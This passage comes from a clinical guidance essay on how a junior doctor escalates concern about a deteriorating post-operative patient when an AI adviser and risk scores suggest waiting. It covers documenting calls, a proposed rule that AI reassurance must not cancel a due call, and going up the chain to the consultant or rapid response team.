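5. **Ask for something definite.** The trauma service's guideline in Upstate's *Notification of Attending/ Response Time* tells residents who need the attending there to say that they must come and see the patient now. The registrar in this case can't easily leave the emergency department, so the doctor should ask who will come instead, and by when.
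6. **Record it.** If the man is getting worse, the call comes before the note.

The doctor might say: "He's grey and clammy two days after a bowel resection, the nurse is worried, and I can't explain it. His NEWS is 2 and the AI adviser suggests repeating his observations in two hours. I don't think that's safe. Can you see him, or should I ring the consultant?"

A note of the episode need not be long. The findings and replies here are invented:

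| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Concern | 03.00. Nurse reports patient grey, clammy and quieter since midnight. |
| Independent findings | 03.10. Abdomen more tender than on the evening round. NEWS 2. Cause unclear, possible leak. |
| AI output | 03.15. AI adviser suggests observation and repeat vital signs in two hours. Predictive model rates him low risk. |
| Reasoning | Not waiting. His appearance does not fit the scores, and neither tool had the examination findings. |
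| Call | 03.20. Phoned registrar with all of the above and asked for an urgent review. |
| Reply | 03.23. Registrar cannot leave, is phoning the consultant, and advises blood tests and a scan. Will ring back by 03.40. |

The times in the note matter because they show what the doctor knew at each point. The GMC's *Extracts from Good medical practice* defines contemporaneous records as those made at the time of the events or as soon as possible afterwards. The doctor should also copy the AI's main suggestion into the note, because the AI may later answer the same question differently.

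Hospitals should be careful about asking for reasons only when a doctor rejects AI advice, because this makes agreeing less work than disagreeing and gives a tired doctor a reason to agree. The New Zealand guidance and Heslin's proposal both lean towards doing this. The FSMB's approach is better in this respect because it expects a rationale either way. If the doctor in this case had decided to wait, the note should have explained why waiting was safe, not just cited the AI.

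### A rule that works in one direction

A simple rule, inferred from the evidence, would cover much of this, although none of these bodies has adopted it. **Clinicians may call because of an AI alert, but they may not skip a call that is already due because the AI's output is reassuring.** A call is due if the patient has met a trigger or someone at the bedside is still worried. A trainee who looks up a routine dose does not have to phone anyone.

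The rule is meant to prevent missed calls, because a patient can die when a clinician doesn't call for help, while an unnecessary call usually takes only minutes. The software may also have no data on the subtle signs that worried the nurse.

The ban on cancelling calls does not add to the number seniors received before the AI arrived, but it does stop AI from reducing that number. Suppose an AI adviser had been reassuring about half of the 54 events that the Harvard residents discussed with attendings. If its reassurance were worthless, attendings would have changed the plan in about 9 of those 27 cases, so the rule would preserve 9 useful calls along with 18 that changed nothing. If the AI were very good, perhaps only one of the 27 calls would have led to a change that mattered. At five minutes each, the other 26 would have taken a little over two hours of attendings' time. That time would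 be well spent if the one change was an emergency operation, but not if it was a different painkiller.

The other half of the rule does add calls. Most ward alerts are false, and sending every one to a senior would create a great deal of work, so the rule uses the word "may". A nurse or trainee can examine the patient first and call if they find something wrong or can't explain the alert. With this discretion, they will sometimes dismiss an alert that was right.

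The concern that seniors may stop listening if trainees call too often applies much more to calls prompted by alerts than to calls that a worried person wants to make. The Harvard residents' experience is some evidence that seniors tolerate frequent calls. According to a commentary in MDedge, most of the residents' calls changed nothing, yet the attendings had wanted every one. But those calls concerned serious events. Staff at Duke cancelled most of the pop-ups from an earlier warning system, and there is no reason to expect more patience from a registrar woken six times a night because of a model's alerts. A hospital with too many calls should raise the alert threshold before it lets AI advise trainees against calling. Some patients would no longer trigger an alert, but staff could still call about them.

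Rattan's argument suggests another objection, that the rule will seem unreasonable once AI judges these patients better than trainees do. A hospital could test whether it does without putting patients at risk, by recording the AI's advice while all the usual calls still went ahead, then counting how often the senior made an important change after the AI had advised waiting. Even if that never happened in 300 such calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Whether 1 percent is acceptable depends on how seriously those patients could have been harmed without the call.

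The rule also doesn't help when the AI reassures a trainee before they start to worry, because there is then no planned call to cancel. It works only if trainees examine the patient and commit to a view before seeing the AI's advice.

### When the senior defers to the tool

If the registrar answers, "If the score and the AI both say wait, then wait," the doctor should ask what about this patient makes waiting safe, because the registrar may also have good clinical reasons. An answer about the abdomen, the operation or the likely diagnosis is a senior's opinion, but an answer that only repeats the software's advice does not add a second opinion to it.

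The doctor should next call the consultant or attending, even though that means going over the registrar's head. The doctor should tell the registrar first, and then tell the consultant that the registrar advised waiting and why the doctor is still worried. The Harvard card stated that attendings wanted the call "day or night". Its triggers also let the nurse ask for the attending directly, which may be easier for a first-year doctor than appearing to defy a registrar.

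If the consultant also relies on the tool, or nobody answers, the doctor or nurse should call the rapid response team. If the patient deteriorates, they should call the team at once, without working up the chain. The team is especially useful because its members will come and look at the patient. At Penn, staff who make a rapid response call must also notify the attending surgeon immediately, which brings the surgeon back into the decision. In England, staff can also use Martha's Rule.

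This guidance is hard to follow for a trainee whose next reference may come from the registrar. The ACGME requires programmes to let residents raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and CRICO advises supervisors to make clear that asking for help is an expected part of safe practice. Trainees will believe this more readily after seeing a senior thank someone for a call that turned out to be unnecessary.

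If the man does have a leak, the doctor should also report the AI adviser's suggestion to wait. The GMC requires doctors to report incidents in which a medical device, including software, put, or could have put, a patient at risk. This applies even if the consultant came in time.
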